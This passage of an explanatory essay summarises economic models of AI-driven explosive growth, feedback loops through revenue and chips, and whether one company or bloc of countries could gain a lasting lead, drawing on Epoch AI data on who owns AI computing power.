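The working paper's model treats the economy as a whole, so it doesn't show which company would gain. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the paper, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth in the model, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in chip research count for several times as much as tasks in making ordinary goods, because chip research has had such high returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years.

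These low thresholds assume that the tasks left to people don't hold back the rest, whereas in Tadepalli's model they do. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, though they show that growth can still explode if AI learns new tasks fast enough. Crossing the threshold only slightly also has little effect for a long time. The two-sector example reaches infinity after 10 years with links of strength 0.5, but would take 100 years with links of strength 0.41.

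### When better models pay for more chips

The loop through the economy also works for a single company. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, "output" can be a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue. A company with better models earns more, buys more chips and data, and uses them to build even better models. They think this is obviously happening already, and it could speed up a company's progress long before AI has any large effect on GDP.

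In their model, the revenue loop adds to the software loop, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. They roughly estimate the software loop at 0.56, so revenue would have to supply the remaining 0.44. If revenue paid only for training chips, and spending on chips rose in step with revenue, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to bring in about 7 percent more revenue. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, revenue would have to roughly triple. That is not much growth for a young company, so the combined feedback could already be self-sustaining for a fast-growing AI developer. However, part of any rise in revenue comes from customers who are only now adopting AI and would have done so without better models.

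The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up their price. That is reasonable for one buyer, but if all AI companies spend their new revenue on chips at once, they mostly bid against each other until factories expand. One company can still grow faster by taking a larger share of the supply, but a company with 12 percent of the world's AI chips can double its share only three times before it has nearly all of them. After that, its stock can grow only as fast as the world's.

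Customers must also want what the feedback improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. An AI might become very good at tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up training code, but hardly more useful to a hospital or a law firm. Its developer's research would then accelerate but its revenue would not, so the company would depend on investors to pay for more chips.

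### Whether self-improvement is the fastest route

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman argues that recursive self-improvement favours a single winner only if it is the fastest route to better AI. If a project could improve faster by working for others and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on everyone else's. Hanson had objected that a project that isolates itself would give up revenue. Hoffman builds a small model of the choice between isolation and trade.

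An AI in this model can spend its effort on improving its own software or on earning money for hardware. Suppose its capability is S^0.7 × H^0.4, where S is now the amount of software and H the amount of hardware, and that each grows in proportion to the effort spent on it. If the AI works only on software, the exponent is 0.7 and growth slows. If it also buys hardware, the exponents add to 1.1 and growth accelerates, so a project that trades eventually pulls ahead of an isolated one.

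Without outside investment, the best split depends only on the exponents. The AI should spend 0.7/1.1 of its effort, or 64 percent, on software and 36 percent on earning money. If hardware gets cheaper, the same effort buys more of it and the split stays the same. Investors' money does change the split. If software and hardware mattered equally, an AI without investors would divide its effort evenly. Once outside money made up more than half of the project's total resources, the AI could spend all its own effort on software and let investors' money buy the hardware. A well-funded project can therefore get new chips without customers, which weakens Hanson's objection for as long as the funding lasts.

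Whether a project can pull ahead depends more on what it sells than on whether it sells anything. Hoffman notes that if companies license their algorithms, anyone can put together a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If companies keep their algorithms secret and sell only what the AI produces, they can gain hardware through trade without sharing their software lead. The leading AI companies do something close to this, although rivals can learn a good deal by training on their models' answers. Hoffman's model leaves that out, because it contains only one project and assumes that nobody can buy or copy its software.

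### When a lead between countries becomes permanent

Trade and reinvestment could also produce a lasting lead without any explosion in software. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs of countries once AI can do all human work. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

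Each gap tends to close as the follower copies, adopts and builds. But better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. A lead becomes what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage when these effects widen the gap faster than the follower can narrow it, so the follower can't catch up in any period that matters to its government.

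If hardware is plentiful, the test resembles the one for two sectors. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20 percent a year if nothing linked them, so that the product of the rates is 0.04. If each gap feeds the other with a strength of 0.1, the product of the links is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the blocs converge. If the strength is 0.3, the product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and they diverge. A 1.5-fold lead in both quality and use would then grow to about 2.25-fold after seven years and fivefold after fourteen. If the gap in quality also feeds itself, as it would in a software intelligence explosion that stayed inside one bloc, the blocs always diverge.

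A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, since it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But the shortage can also hold back the follower. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and power plants faster than its hardware advantage wears off, the follower falls further behind each year.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and in about half the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it grew. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent, while the share that converged stayed close to a fifth.

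These shares depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The gap in AI quality was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and under the chosen range this happens more than 60 percent of the time. The top of the range combines Eth and Davidson's estimates for a software intelligence explosion with an assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much survives copying, and the simulations can't help settle that because it is one of their assumptions.

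Sytsma also simulated a follower that takes measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth once the leader is five times as rich. At medium strength, these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the cases where the lead came from reinvestment or wider use, but in only 6 percent of those where the gap in quality fed itself.

Gaps between companies in the same bloc should close more easily than gaps between blocs. Two American AI companies can hire each other's staff and rent chips from the same suppliers, whereas export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Several American companies might therefore stay level with one another while pulling away from China.

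### The small team of 2008 and the companies of today

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together were probably using less than half. Rapid growth in revenue and funding had let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

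This changes the arithmetic behind Hanson's doubt. In his version, a project with a thousandth of the world's AI researchers had to make them 999 times as productive as everyone else's to match the rest of the world's output. If AIs do the research and output is proportional to chips, a company with 12 percent of the chips needs software only about 7 times as efficient as its rivals'. That gain is far more plausible, though the company would still have to keep it secret.

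But the leading developers mostly don't own the chips they use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, which is also one of its closest rivals. The imagined team of 2008 could have grown unnoticed on its own computers, but a company that suddenly wanted ten times as many chips today would have to ask its suppliers, which could raise their prices, demand a stake or refuse.

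Owning chips would reduce this dependence, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Google comes closest to having more than one of the three loops in-house, since it trains leading models, designs its own AI chips and owns a large stock of them. It divides that stock among its AI laboratory, its other services and its cloud customers, so it could move much more computing power into research if it were willing to give up the income. It would still need TSMC to make the next generation of chips.
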